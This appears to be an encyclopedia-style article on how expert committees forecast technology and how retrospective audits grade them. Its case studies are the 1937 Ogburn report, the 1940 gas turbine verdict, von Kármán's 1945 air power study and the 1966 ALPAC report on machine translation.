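# How Expert Committees Err When They Forecast Technology: Evidence from Retrospective Audits

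## Expert committees and how their forecasts are audited

A technology forecast predicts what a technology will be able to do, how widely people will use it, or when it will arrive. Governments rely on these forecasts when they fund research, weapons or energy supplies that will matter decades later. Few officials know the relevant fields well, so they ask panels of experts. American officials were already doing this in the 1930s, and recent panels have covered artificial intelligence.

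The target dates of many older forecasts have now passed, and researchers have gone back to check some of them. A *retrospective audit* systematically compares a group's forecasts with what later happened. The auditor lists the predictions, marks each one right or wrong, and counts the results. The count depends heavily on how the experts produced their text and on several choices the auditor has to make.

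### Who writes the forecasts

The best-known expert committees in the United States are those of the National Research Council (NRC), long the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences and its sister academies, though newer reports appear under the name of the National Academies. An NRC committee writes a *consensus report*, which all or nearly all members have agreed to sign. *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016), an appendix from the US Environmental Protection Agency, reprints the booklets in which the Academies explained the procedure to new members. The Academies first agree on a statement of task with the sponsor, usually a federal agency, before anyone picks the members. Some ten to twenty unpaid volunteers then meet over six months to two years, taking evidence in public and deliberating in private. Individual members often draft chapters, but the whole committee is the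 author of record and signs off on the draft. Outside experts, whose names the committee does not know, then comment on it. The committee must answer their comments but need not accept them, and everyone signs again before release.

A member who disagrees may publish a dissent, but most committees end up unanimous. The National Academies warn members against unanimous conclusions "so limited that they fail to contribute" to understanding the issue. They ask outside reviewers to judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, regardless of whether they agree with the findings. That is the right test for most scientific questions, but in forecasting it could favour a member who extends an existing trend over one who expects a *discontinuity*, a change much larger or faster than the earlier trend implied. The first member can cite a series of measurements, while the second often has only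 an argument.

Some bodies have their own staff write the report, as Congress's Office of Technology Assessment did, and ask a panel of outsiders for advice and criticism. The advisers do not sign the report, so the staff can describe a disagreement without negotiating a compromise. The staff usually write a *technology assessment*, which studies a technology's likely development and effects to inform policy. It may contain no forecast, which leaves an auditor with little to grade.

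In a *Delphi survey*, experts forecast without meeting. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own, over two or more rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, devised the method because they distrusted committees. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) lists the problems with open discussion that concerned them: a dominant person can sway the others, irrelevant talk can affect the outcome, and members may conform to the prevailing view. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) summarizes the method as three features: anonymity, controlled feedback between rounds, and a statistical summary instead of an agreed text.

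*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) is an early and much-cited example of how expert panels produce forecasts. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and sorted them into six panels for four rounds. They asked the panel on scientific breakthroughs to name inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and the replies produced 49 items. In the next round, each expert assigned probabilities to every item across a set of future periods. Gordon and Helmer used these to calculate the year by which each expert thought the item had an even chance of being achieved. For "reliable weather forecasts" the median year was 1975, with a quarter of the panel's estimates falling before 1972 and a quarter after 1988.

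The panel then saw how its answers were distributed, and Gordon and Helmer invited dissenters to give reasons. The answers converged on chemical control of heredity, where the middle half of the estimates ran from 1982 to 2033 in one round and from 1989 to 2015 in the next. Across all the repeated questions, the typical final spread was five-eighths of the original. Dalkey reports that most of this convergence comes between the first and second rounds, and that accuracy also rises with repetition on questions where researchers can check the answers. But a narrow spread on a fifty-year question is not a sign of accuracy. Gordon and Helmer had reworded many questions between rounds, so some of the agreement may only mean that panelists had come to understand the questions in the same way. They also conceded that feedback itself exerts a mild social pressure.

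### Three different errors

An expert committee can omit a development from its forecast, misjudge how far it will go, or get its timing wrong. Each error requires different evidence to establish, though critics tend to group all three as "the experts got it wrong".

An *omission* is an important development that the forecast did not mention. To identify omissions, an auditor needs a list of the period's important developments that someone compiled without consulting the report, and must then search the report for each one. The auditor should also read the statement of task, because NRC committees may not go beyond it and the sponsor may have left the topic out. If the experts mentioned a technology but dismissed it, they misjudged its extent rather than omitted it.

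Auditors measure errors of extent by checking what level the technology had reached at the target date, such as how efficient a device was or how many people owned one. They measure errors of date by finding the year in which the technology passed the level the experts had named. One miss can often count as either. Suppose, to use an example from *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), that a panel expects solar cells to reach 40% efficiency by 2005, and they reach only 36%. The panel overshot by four percentage points. If the cells then reach 40% in 2008, its forecast was also three years early. An auditor who records only dates will correctly describe the panel as slightly hasty, while one who records only levels will correctly describe it as slightly too hopeful about performance. If the technology stalls at 36% for good, only the error of extent can be measured,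 because there is no date to record.

Omissions, unlike other errors, do not affect the usual score. An auditor normally divides the number of correct statements by the number of statements graded, and a development that the committee never mentioned is in neither number. A committee could make twenty correct predictions about better propeller aircraft, never mention the jet engine, and score 100%.

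Omissions matter most for discontinuities, the developments that experts are least able to name in advance. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that a study like theirs "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected". They tried to get round the problem by first asking panellists about needed inventions, on the principle that necessity is the mother of invention, but an item that no panellist thought of in the first round had little chance of acquiring a date in later ones. Auditors often exclude omissions on purpose. *What we got wrong*, a review of past predictions by the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), sets aside events that forecasters missed, such as the Arab Spring and Brexit, and studies only predictions that did not come true. This is a reasonable way to limit a study, but it cannot show whether experts overlook discontinuities.

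### From a report to a score

An auditor first turns a report's prose into a list of claims that a grader can check. The text of National Academies reports is stable, because under *Principles and practices that guide our work* the institution neither withdraws nor revises reports that have passed its review, apart from rare minor corrections soon after publication. Mullins, whose audit covers forecasts made at least ten years ahead, extracted 769 statements from sixteen documents and applied a written lexicon so that every grader would interpret vague words the same way. In the lexicon, "soon" means one to five years, and "significant" growth means more than 15%. "Will", "should", "likely" and "probably" all count as predictions that the event will happen. The audit excludes statements with "may", "could" or "perhaps", because they don't commit the forecaster to a prediction.

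Some such rules are unavoidable, but they have drawbacks. A committee whose members must all sign its report is likely to write "may" where they disagreed, so an audit that discards those sentences tests the committee on the questions its members found easy. Treating "likely" like "will" also discards information about how confident the experts were. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that a forecaster who is right half the time should be judged differently after claiming 90% confidence than after claiming 50%.

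Other statements pass the lexicon but still cannot be graded. Muehlhauser's essay gives the example of Gordon and Helmer's prediction of reliable weather forecasts for 1972 to 1988, which nobody can grade because the panel never said what accuracy would count as reliable. He contrasts it with a 1972 forecast that the carbon dioxide concentration would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check against the measurements. Gordon and Helmer's RAND study also included a forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type weapon by 1984. Mullins's researchers noticed that the bazooka had existed since 1942 and concluded that they were probably misreading the forecast.

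The choice of graders also matters. Mullins had researchers look for two independent sources on each event, and a senior analyst checked their work. They were able to settle 435 of the 761 statements they had judged fit to assess. 41% of those took moderate or heavy interpretation, so two careful graders could have marked a fair number of them differently.

Next the auditor has to decide how near is near enough. Hardly any event arrives in exactly the predicted year, so auditors set a *success window*, the span of dates around the predicted one within which they count a forecast as correct. Mullins made it proportional to the *horizon*, the number of years between making a forecast and the date it names:

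predicted date ± 30% of the horizon

A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has a ten-year horizon, so it succeeds if the event happens within three years of the forecast date, in 1997–2003. For a forecast made in 1990 for 2020, the window is nine years on either side.

Letting the window grow makes some sense, because in the 1964 survey the experts' own disagreement grew for more distant forecasts. The middle half of their answers typically covered a span about as long as the time remaining to the median date. But a panel that succeeds equally often at ten years and at thirty has not been equally precise, because the thirty-year window is three times as wide. Mullins called the 30% figure subjective and reran the tests with other widths, from zero to 100%. At 100%, a ten-year forecast would succeed if the event came at any time in the following twenty years.

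Even with a defensible window, a score is hard to interpret on its own. Whether 40% correct is a good result depends on how hard the questions were, and a panel can raise its score by predicting things that nobody doubted. Muehlhauser complains that auditors can seldom compare the experts with a simple alternative, such as *trend extrapolation*, which extends a measured series like cost or performance into the future.

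### Why timing scores can mislead

A success rate does not show whether a panel tends to expect things too soon or too late. For that, auditors use the *signed error*, the actual date minus the predicted date. If experts predict 1990 and the event comes in 1987, the signed error is −3: it came earlier than forecast, and the experts were too pessimistic. A positive error means that they were too optimistic. (Optimism here concerns speed only. The event may be a disaster.)

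An event has no actual date until it happens, so auditors can compute signed errors only for *realised* forecasts, those whose events had happened by the time of the audit, whether or not on time. Suppose a panel makes ten forecasts, each with a twenty-year horizon, and an auditor checks them in year 30.

| Forecast | Year the event came | Signed error | Inside the 30% window (years 14–26)? |
|---|---|---|---|
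| A | 12 | −8 | No |
| B | 16 | −4 | Yes |
| C | 20 | 0 | Yes |
| D | 24 | +4 | Yes |
| E to J (six forecasts) | Not by year 30 | At least +10 each | No |

The panel was optimistic by a wide margin, but it looks pessimistic if only the realised forecasts are counted. Those four have a mean signed error of (−8 − 4 + 0 + 4) / 4 = −2 years. The other six are each already ten years late, so the mean over all ten is at least (−8 + 60) / 10 = +5.2 years.

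The distortion in this example comes from the date of the audit, not from cheating or miscounting. In year 30 an auditor can observe an event that came up to twenty years early but none that came more than ten years late, so the most overoptimistic forecasts drop out of the average. Waiting longer shrinks the bias but never removes it if some of the events will not happen at all. An easier safeguard is to report the share of forecasts realised alongside the average error, or to use the median error over all forecasts, which here must be at least +10 whatever happens to E to J. The problem also arises in real audits, as in Mullins's, where the timing figures cover 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis.

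The success rate avoids this problem because the six missing events count as failures, so the panel scores three out of ten. But it does not distinguish forecast A, which was too pessimistic, from the six that were too optimistic. An auditor needs both measures to know how often a panel erred and in which direction.

### Other hazards

A grader who knows the outcome may read a vague sentence as a prediction of it, or treat an omission as obvious when it was not obvious at the time. Graders can also have a stake in the verdict. *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21* (Lyons, Chait and Willcox, 2008) graded an NRC forecast written for the US Army. Lyons had once directed the Army Research Laboratory, and Chait had been chief scientist of the Army command that equips the troops. Famous failures are poor evidence about experts in general, because, as *Failures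 in technology forecasting?* argues, people looking for a handful of blunders could find them almost as easily if experts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time. Finally, a forecast can change what happens. Technicians heeded the warnings that computers would crash on 1 January 2000 and repaired them in time. EUISS counts this as a successful warning, but a naive audit would count it as a failed forecast.

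## American committees before and during the Second World War

In June 1937 the National Resources Committee, a New Deal planning agency, published *Technological trends and national policy, including social implications of new inventions* (1937), one of the first attempts by an American committee to forecast technology across the whole economy. William Ogburn, a University of Chicago sociologist, directed the research. He had earlier directed President Hoover's committee on social trends (*Innovation Without the Word*, 2013). According to Time's *Whither Technology?*, President Roosevelt took the 450,000-word report on a weekend cruise down the Potomac and endorsed it.

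Later critics have been harder on Ogburn's report. They usually charge that its experts missed antibiotics, radar, the jet engine and nuclear energy, all of which became very important within ten years. Discussions of the report often include two other cases. In 1940 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences judged the gas turbine too heavy for aircraft, although a jet had already flown in Germany. In 1945 a group under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán told the Army Air Forces to expect supersonic aircraft and long-range missiles, and many people still regard its study as a model for technology forecasting.

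### Thirteen inventions

Ogburn's group asked the government to start studying thirteen inventions immediately. Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937) lists them: the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres made from cellulose, "synthetic fiber", prefabricated houses, television, facsimile transmission, automobile trailers, gasoline from coal, steep-flight aircraft such as helicopters, and "tray agriculture", now known as hydroponics. "Synthetic fiber" is probably a misprint for synthetic rubber, since the list already includes artificial fibres and a syndicated newspaper summary, *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, has synthetic rubber in its place.

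About half of these were good choices. Cotton pickers, air conditioning, plastics, photoelectric cells, synthetic rubber and television all became ordinary parts of American life within a generation. Helicopters succeeded, but the autogyro, which the experts had also listed, did not. Rayon and other cellulose fibres soon had to compete with nylon, which DuPont had made in its laboratory in 1935 but did not announce until 1938. Gasoline from coal kept German aircraft flying during the war but never became a large American industry. Hydroponics stayed small for decades. The facsimile machine did reach offices, but the experts had also imagined it printing newspapers in the home, and by 1947 Ogburn himself was unsure that it would. Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist* reproduces a passage in which he pointed out that a printed paper sent by mail was a cheap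 substitute, and that only farmers with electricity could buy the machine.

The cotton picker is the most impressive entry, because the group also tried to foresee its consequences. According to the newspaper summary, the experts asked whether the South's surplus labour would flood the northern and western cities, and warned that the effect on Black Americans could be catastrophic. Machines picked little of the crop in 1950 and nearly all of it by the end of the 1960s. Millions of Black southerners did move to the cities, though war work drew many of them there before the machines arrived. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from that period with the outcomes and found that people were significantly worse at predicting the effects of technology than at predicting the technology itself.

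These forecasts would be difficult to score. The experts wrote that the thirteen inventions "may soon be widely used" and that air conditioning "may or may not" affect southern cities within a generation, and they phrased the point about migration as a question. All three would be excluded under the lexicon Mullins used in his audit.

### The four famous omissions

None of the four technologies that critics name is among the thirteen. That shows only that the group did not give them priority, since the list is only part of a 388-page report. The remit also matters, because the chapters on particular fields ranged from agriculture and mining to power, chemicals and construction, but none dealt with medicine. The table shows what a well-read committee could have known in June 1937.

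| Technology | Public by June 1937 | Secret or unknown in June 1937 |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Alexander Fleming's 1929 paper on penicillin; sulfa drugs that cured bacterial infections | Whether anyone could purify penicillin and use it as a drug |
| Radar | Radio echoes from the upper atmosphere; an obstacle detector on the liner *Normandie* | Military sets that could find aircraft at long range |
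| Jet engine | The 1930 patent of Frank Whittle, a British air force officer; an unfavourable American study | Test engines that first ran in Germany and Britain in 1937 |
| Nuclear energy | The neutron, artificial radioactivity and much speculation | Fission, which nobody had yet discovered |

The charge is weakest for nuclear energy. The National Academies' *The Academy in World War II* reports that the physicist Niels Bohr brought the news of fission to the United States in January 1939, a year and a half after Ogburn's group had published. Almost a hundred articles on the subject had appeared by that October. In 1940, however, the National Research Council set up a committee to which journals submitted papers on uranium and other defence-related work before printing them, and within a year 237 journals were cooperating. A committee that relied on the open literature would have learned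 less about new uranium research in 1941 than in 1939.

Secrecy also explains much of the experts' failure to forecast radar and jets. The principles were public, but the results that would have persuaded a sceptic were in military laboratories or private workshops. Their failure to forecast antibiotics is the hardest to excuse. They could hardly have picked out penicillin, which most bacteriologists were ignoring, but they could have made a broader forecast that drugs would soon cure many bacterial infections. Newspapers had reported in December 1936 that a sulfa drug had saved the life of President Roosevelt's son.

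Even if the experts had listed all four of the famous omissions, they would probably have made large errors about when each would arrive. Ogburn's group had studied nineteen useful inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913. On average, 24 years passed between the first working model or patent and the first practical use, another 14 before commercial success, and 12 more before important use, or about fifty years in all. Such long delays are a sensible reason to concentrate on inventions that already exist, and three of the four omissions did exist in some form by June 1937. But the average would have put the important use of penicillin in 1979, fifty years after Fleming's paper, and that of the jet engine in 1987, fifty years after the first one. Penicillin was in mass production and jets were in combat by 1944, because governments at war had paid to compress decades of development into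 a few years.

### Why the gas turbine looked too heavy

The Academy committee made a different mistake. It considered the gas turbine but misjudged how widely it could be used, dismissing it for aircraft. In 1938 a naval officer had sent the Navy an enthusiastic report on Swiss gas turbines, and the Navy asked the Academy whether such engines could drive ships. After almost two years of study, the committee recommended a naval gas turbine programme. Its notorious verdict on aircraft was an aside in a June 1940 report that was otherwise favourable to the new engine.

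The committee compared the gas turbine with the aircraft piston engine it would have to replace, which then weighed about 1.1 pounds per horsepower. A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas spin a turbine, but the turbine also has to drive the compressor, and only the power left over is useful. In the power station set that the Swiss firm Brown Boveri built for Neuchâtel in 1939, the turbine produced about 15,400 kilowatts and the compressor used 11,400, leaving 4,000. A 4,000-kilowatt engine therefore needed far more machinery than its output suggests. Hotter gas would leave more useful power, but it would also weaken the turbine blades. Even allowing for the higher temperatures that engineers expected to reach soon, the committee put the minimum weight at 13 to 15 pounds per horsepower, about twelve to fourteen times that of a piston engine, and concluded that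 existing materials could not close the gap.

The arithmetic was correct, but the committee was wrong to treat the estimate of 13 to 15 pounds as a limit on what anyone could build. The figure would have suited machinery for ships and power stations, whose builders had little reason to save weight. The committee also left out how much small improvements can raise a gas turbine's useful output. If the Neuchâtel turbine had delivered 10% more power with the same compressor, it would have produced 16,940 kilowatts and left 5,540 after driving the compressor, 38% more useful output from a machine of much the same size.

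The unit was misleading as well. Pounds per horsepower suits an engine that turns a shaft, whereas a jet engine pushes the aircraft directly and gives roughly the same thrust over a wide range of speeds. The faster the aircraft goes, the more power that thrust represents:

horsepower = thrust in pounds × speed in miles per hour / 375

The Whittle engine in the first British jet weighed roughly 600 pounds and gave about 860 pounds of thrust. At 338 miles per hour, about the aircraft's top speed with that engine, the thrust was equivalent to 775 horsepower, so the engine weighed less than 0.8 pounds per horsepower. At 100 miles per hour, the figure for the same engine is 2.6 pounds per horsepower. By the early 1950s, gas turbines that turned propellers were also below the supposed limit, at less than a pound per horsepower.

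An older American study had gone wrong over speed. Buckingham, in *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*, a 1923 report from the Bureau of Standards, calculated that at 250 miles per hour a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller engine. The share of a jet's energy that goes into moving the aircraft is approximately

2 / (1 + exhaust speed / flight speed)

A jet with an exhaust speed of, say, 1,250 miles per hour has a propulsive efficiency of 33% when the aircraft flies at 250 miles per hour and 57% at 500. Buckingham was right about the aircraft of 1923, but people mistakenly kept repeating his conclusion after aircraft had become much faster.

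The committee's verdict was out of date before it appeared. The German Heinkel He 178 had made the first jet flight nearly ten months earlier, on 27 August 1939, and the British Gloster E.28/39 followed on 15 May 1941. Both projects were secret, so the members can't be blamed for not knowing about them, but they might have paid more attention to American work. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a history of American jet research, shows a compact eight-stage compressor that two engineers at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government's aviation research agency, designed in 1938.

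NACA's own planners, however, were also thinking about piston engines. *Engines and Innovation* (NASA, 2023) describes the engine laboratory in Cleveland that a special committee under George Mead had designed with great care. Its staff spent most of the war fixing faults in piston engines, and by 1943 a member of NACA's engine committee was complaining that they were "mopping up ground already covered". The laboratory's expensive new altitude wind tunnel was first run in February 1944, with a jet engine inside. Most of what Mead's committee had planned was obsolete by the end of the war.

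American committees changed their minds once they had better information. In the spring of 1941, after news of the European work reached Washington, NACA formed a special committee on jet propulsion, which soon backed several turbine designs. The main engine makers got no development contracts because the Army thought they were too busy with war production, according to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *Early Gas Turbines* (2012). General Electric, Westinghouse and Allis-Chalmers took the lead instead. An American jet flew in October 1942 on engines derived from Whittle's. The Academy committee's mistake may therefore have harmed the country less than its fame suggests.

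### Von Kármán's 1945 study

Von Kármán had been a member of the gas turbine committee. Four years later Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, asked him to forecast the future of air power. The Air Force has tried to repeat the resulting study, *Toward New Horizons*, ever since. Because von Kármán took part in both efforts, it is hard to explain the committee's failure and the later study's success by a difference in talent.

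Gorn (1994) writes in *Prophecy Fulfilled* that Arnold offered to let von Kármán answer only to him, take as long as he needed, and choose his own methods and most of his own people. Von Kármán recruited about three dozen people, mainly university scientists, along with a few from industry whom some Air Forces officials did not want. The group included the physicist Edward Purcell and the leading aerodynamicist Hugh Dryden. The specialists wrote separate volumes on subjects such as high-speed aerodynamics and high-temperature materials, and von Kármán drew out the main conclusions without having to negotiate a single text that everyone would sign.

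But the group was closely tied to its sponsor. It was an office attached to Arnold's headquarters, and Arnold had told the scientists beforehand to concentrate on supersonic aircraft, crewless aeroplanes, deadlier bombs, communications, atomic energy and several other subjects. He had in effect written much of the list of breakthroughs himself. He did free the scientists from his current problems, telling them to "forget the past" and treat existing equipment only as a starting point, which was the reverse of what the Army was asking of the Cleveland laboratory.

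They also examined German wartime research. In May 1945 von Kármán reached a research institute near Braunschweig, its buildings disguised as farmhouses, where he went through the papers and questioned the staff. The Americans collected about three million documents in all, weighing 1,500 tons. Those from Braunschweig covered swept wings, ejection seats and the effects of high speed on the human body. *Where We Stand*, the first of his two summary reports, has tables on German jet aircraft and the development of rockets, and a diagram of a rocket with a range of 6,000 miles. Much of what now reads as foresight was therefore a skilled account of machines that Germany had already built or tested. This was useful work, but much easier than the task Ogburn's group had faced in 1937.

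Von Kármán expected aircraft to fly well beyond the speed of sound, unmanned weapons to reach targets thousands of miles away, missiles to home in on aircraft, and crews to navigate and land in any weather. All of this came about, and the Bell X-1 broke the sound barrier within two years. He also thought that only extremely fast aircraft and missiles could get through future defences, but the subsonic B-52 served as the main American bomber for decades. He encouraged work on nuclear-powered aircraft, and the government spent about a billion dollars on it before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961, without any aircraft ever having flown on nuclear power.

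Not all the pictures in *Prophecy Fulfilled* support its title. The illustrations to von Kármán's second summary report include the B-52 and the X-1, but also two aircraft that remained experiments: the X-13, which took off vertically, and the X-21, which had a special low-drag wing. Another picture shows the Snark, an unmanned winged missile with an intercontinental range, which became operational in 1961 and left service within months because ballistic missiles had made it obsolete.

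Some of the successful forecasts also count for less because the sponsor could make them come true. The Air Force adopted von Kármán's two main recommendations, for a permanent scientific board and a separate research command, and then paid for much of what he had described. In a tribute published after von Kármán's death in 1963, Leavitt credited the group's analysis of German rockets with spurring the American intercontinental missile programme. The analysis may have helped, but officials pressed ahead with the Atlas missile only in 1954, once hydrogen bombs had become small enough for a rocket to carry. The historian Dik Daso thinks highly of von Kármán, but his study for Air University still attributes much of the progress to "dumb luck and happenstance".

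The Air Force held four more large forecasting exercises between 1957 and 1986, and another, *New World Vistas*, in 1995. Gorn (1988), in *Harnessing the Genie*, shows that outside scientists lost influence with each new study up to 1986, while officers with technical training took over. Von Kármán again led the first of the four, which met over two summers at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik between the two sessions, in October 1957, and the 1958 session in particular struggled with the military uses of space. Gorn regrets the loss of independence, but he describes how the studies were organised and doesn't count right and wrong forecasts, so his book can't show that the independent scientists were more accurate.

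### Did individuals do better?

Eminent people who were under no pressure to agree with a committee made the same mistakes as the committees in the first two cases, which are usually taken to show that committees miss breakthroughs. Adolph Meyer, the chief engineer at Brown Boveri, was a leading expert on gas turbines, but he did not believe one could ever be light enough to fly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost*. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine", a remark that The Irish Times' *Future imperfect* includes in a collection of such blunders.

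Other individuals were right, including Whittle and Vladimir Pavlecka, an engineer who kept arguing for the gas turbine in America while experts told him it would not work. But both men were promoting a particular machine, and we remember them because it worked. An official in 1937 would have had to distinguish them from all the other inventors who were just as confident.

Even scientists who proved right about nuclear energy could be uncertain. Rutherford's confidence so annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard that he looked for a way to release nuclear energy, and in 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction. *Existential risks* notes that historians still argue about exactly when he had the idea and how much of the problem he had solved. He spent years testing the wrong elements, and in December 1938, when chemists in Berlin had just split uranium, he wrote to the British Admiralty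 to withdraw the patent. In 1939, after the discovery of fission, Enrico Fermi still called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When his colleagues pressed him, he said that he meant ten percent, which was far too high a chance for a government to ignore. *Failures in technology forecasting?* treats this as a warning about forecasts made in words rather than numbers.

Francis Clauser, an aeronautical engineer, blamed the profession rather than the committee. In a 1967 Academy report, excerpted in Deep Plum's *Conservatives*, he wrote that engineers and scientists are so conscious of the problems in front of them that they imagine a natural barrier just ahead. This fits the gas turbine case very well. But Clauser was giving an impression, and when Wise compared forecasts from 1890 to 1940, he found that predictions that things would stay as they were did neither significantly better nor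 significantly worse than predictions of change. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were coming true, and technical expertise made little difference. Wise did not compare committees with individuals, but his results give no reason to think that an official in 1937 would have got a better forecast by asking one brilliant person instead of a committee.

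## The 1966 report on machine translation

The National Academy of Sciences' negative verdict on machine translation held up much better than its verdict on the aircraft gas turbine. In November 1966 an NRC committee reported that computers could not usefully translate scientific text and that nobody could tell when they would. The committee looked right for about twenty years, but anyone with a phone can now get a good translation free. American funding for the research shrank after the report, so the committee may have helped its own forecast come true.

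By 1963, the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) had funded machine translation research for about a decade, mainly in the hope of reading Soviet science cheaply. That October, the NSF's director asked the Academy for advice on behalf of all three. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. After one early member resigned, the others were a psychologist, a linguist, a computer scientist and two men who had worked on machine translation. John Hutchins, a historian of the field, writes in his retrospective *ALPAC* (1996) that both men had lost faith in its progress. Pierce wrote in the covering letter to ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), that the evidence had "led us all to the same conclusions".

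The committee held that such research deserved money either as good science or because it promised early practical benefits. It judged machine translation by the practical standard, since the sponsors were paying for practical benefits. It also defined machine translation strictly, as turning foreign text into useful English without a human translator or editor.

### Cost, speed and quality

The Air Force ran the main American system, in which a machine translated Russian into rough English and people then corrected it, a step called postediting. The committee estimated what an agency would pay to translate 11 million Russian words a year by this method and others.

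| Method | Quality, in the committee's view | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on staff | Good | $440,000 |
| Outside contractors | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Machine with postediting | Fair | $400,000 |
| Machine alone | Unsatisfactory | $80,000 or more |
| Translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |

Hutchins (2014) sums up the report as finding machine translation "twice as expensive" as human translation. The report's figures come close to that only when the comparison is with the Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that paid specialists to translate part-time at home. Postedited machine output was slightly cheaper than the work of staff translators, but it was slow. The Air Force took 109 days to deliver an average document, largely because of waits for editing and production, while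 the Service promised 50 pages in 15 days.

John Carroll, the psychologist on the committee, tested the quality of machine translation. He took sentences from three human and three machine translations of a Russian book, mixed them up, and asked 18 Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian to rate how intelligible each was on a scale from 1 to 9. The human translations had average ratings from 7.36 to 8.30, and the machine translations from 4.73 to 5.72. Carroll had defined a score of 5 as a sentence whose general idea was intelligible "only after considerable study".

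Uncorrected output was so cheap that it might still have been worth using. The committee therefore worked out the saving per thousand words, counting the readers' time as a cost:

saving = human cost − machine cost − (hourly pay × number of readers × extra reading hours)

At the Service's price of $21.60 and a machine cost of $7.63, machine translation saves $13.97 per thousand words before counting readers' time. Each reader needs an extra 0.08 hours, which costs 80 cents at pay of $10 an hour. The machine therefore saves money with up to 17 readers and loses money with 18 or more. One agency distributed 175 copies of most of its translations, which would mean a loss of about $126 per thousand words if one person read each copy.

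The break-even point depends on an uncertain estimate of the extra reading time. The committee used Carroll's finding that machine output took about twice as long to read. ALPAC also cites a test by the American Institutes for Research in which readers of raw output were only 21% slower, though they understood much less. With that figure, the machine would break even at between 65 and 85 readers. This is still well below 175, so the conclusion holds, but the committee was right to offer its estimates "with diffidence".

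### Verdict, forecast and advice

The committee made three claims that people often confuse. One was that no existing system could produce useful translations of general scientific text without human help. The evidence for this was strong, but it depended on what counted as useful. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, found that 16 to 20 scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had been using unedited machine translations regularly for two years. They were satisfied because the translations came much faster than human ones, "although no one is raving about the grammatical beauty".

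The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It granted that useful machine translation might arrive suddenly but thought this "very unlikely", and gave no date or probability. It also printed a letter from Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT. Yngve agreed that current systems were useless without postediting, but he was convinced that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible, and that if it was possible at all, faster computers would make it economical. He wrote that it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers could gain the necessary knowledge.

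The advice on funding was milder than its reputation. The committee asked the sponsors to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, including experiments in translation. It also wanted practical work on making human translation faster and cheaper. But it wrote that nobody could sensibly justify the linguistics research by any foreseeable improvement in practical translation. In a letter printed at the front of the report, Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's science policy committee, referred to a "recommended reduction of support" for short-term translation work. An official who wanted to cut translation research could easily have found a reason in these statements. Brooks feared that sponsors would cut linguistics too, so Pierce asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year for it.

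### The forecast at later dates

A forecast without a date has no success window. If "immediate" means within five years at most, like "soon" in Mullins's lexicon, that part of the forecast expired by 1971. "Predictable" is harder to grade because it is a claim about what anyone could have known in 1966, which the later success of machine translation cannot refute. The table therefore covers two simpler questions for each period.

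| Date | What was new | Was unedited output useful? | Was it as good as a professional's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Improved systems of the same kind | To some specialists | No |
| 1990 | Commercial systems, first statistical experiments | Mostly in narrow subjects | Rarely |
| 2000 | Free translation on the web | To the public, for the gist | No |
| 2016 | Neural networks | For most everyday purposes | Sometimes, between major languages |
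| 2026 | Language models | Yes | Often, between major languages |

The committee's forecast held up well over the first decade, particularly compared with the rival forecast. R. Ross Macdonald, the director of Georgetown University's translation project, told Nelson that "freely usable machine translation" would be available within four or five years. By 1972, it was available only to readers as tolerant as those at Oak Ridge. The committee was also right about machine aids. It praised an office in Luxembourg where a computer searched past work for the sentences most like the one the translator was working on. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the translation memories in professionals' software now do much the same.

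By about 1990, opinion on the American report was divided. A committee of the Japan Electronic Industry Development Association (JEIDA), with members from companies developing translation systems, reviewed it item by item and concluded in *A Japanese View of Machine Translation* (1989) that its forecasts of both the technology and the demand had been wrong. But according to the National Research Council's *Report of a Symposium on Japanese to English Machine Translation* (1990), even developers at the Washington symposium in December 1989 thought general-purpose systems of publication quality were 10 to 20 years away. JEIDA was asking whether the systems had practical uses, and by then some did. On demand, JEIDA's argument was stronger than the American committee's. It estimated the Japanese translation market at roughly 800 billion yen, or about $6 billion, whereas the American committee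 had estimated the whole American market of the mid-1960s at $22 million.

In 1990 researchers at IBM described a system that learned to translate by using the bilingual proceedings of the Canadian parliament. It estimated which words and phrases in one language tended to match those in the other, and used hardly any grammar. The committee had quoted with approval Yngve's argument that adequate translation would have to wait until machines could "understand" the text. Statistical systems later produced rough but useful translations without any theory of meaning.

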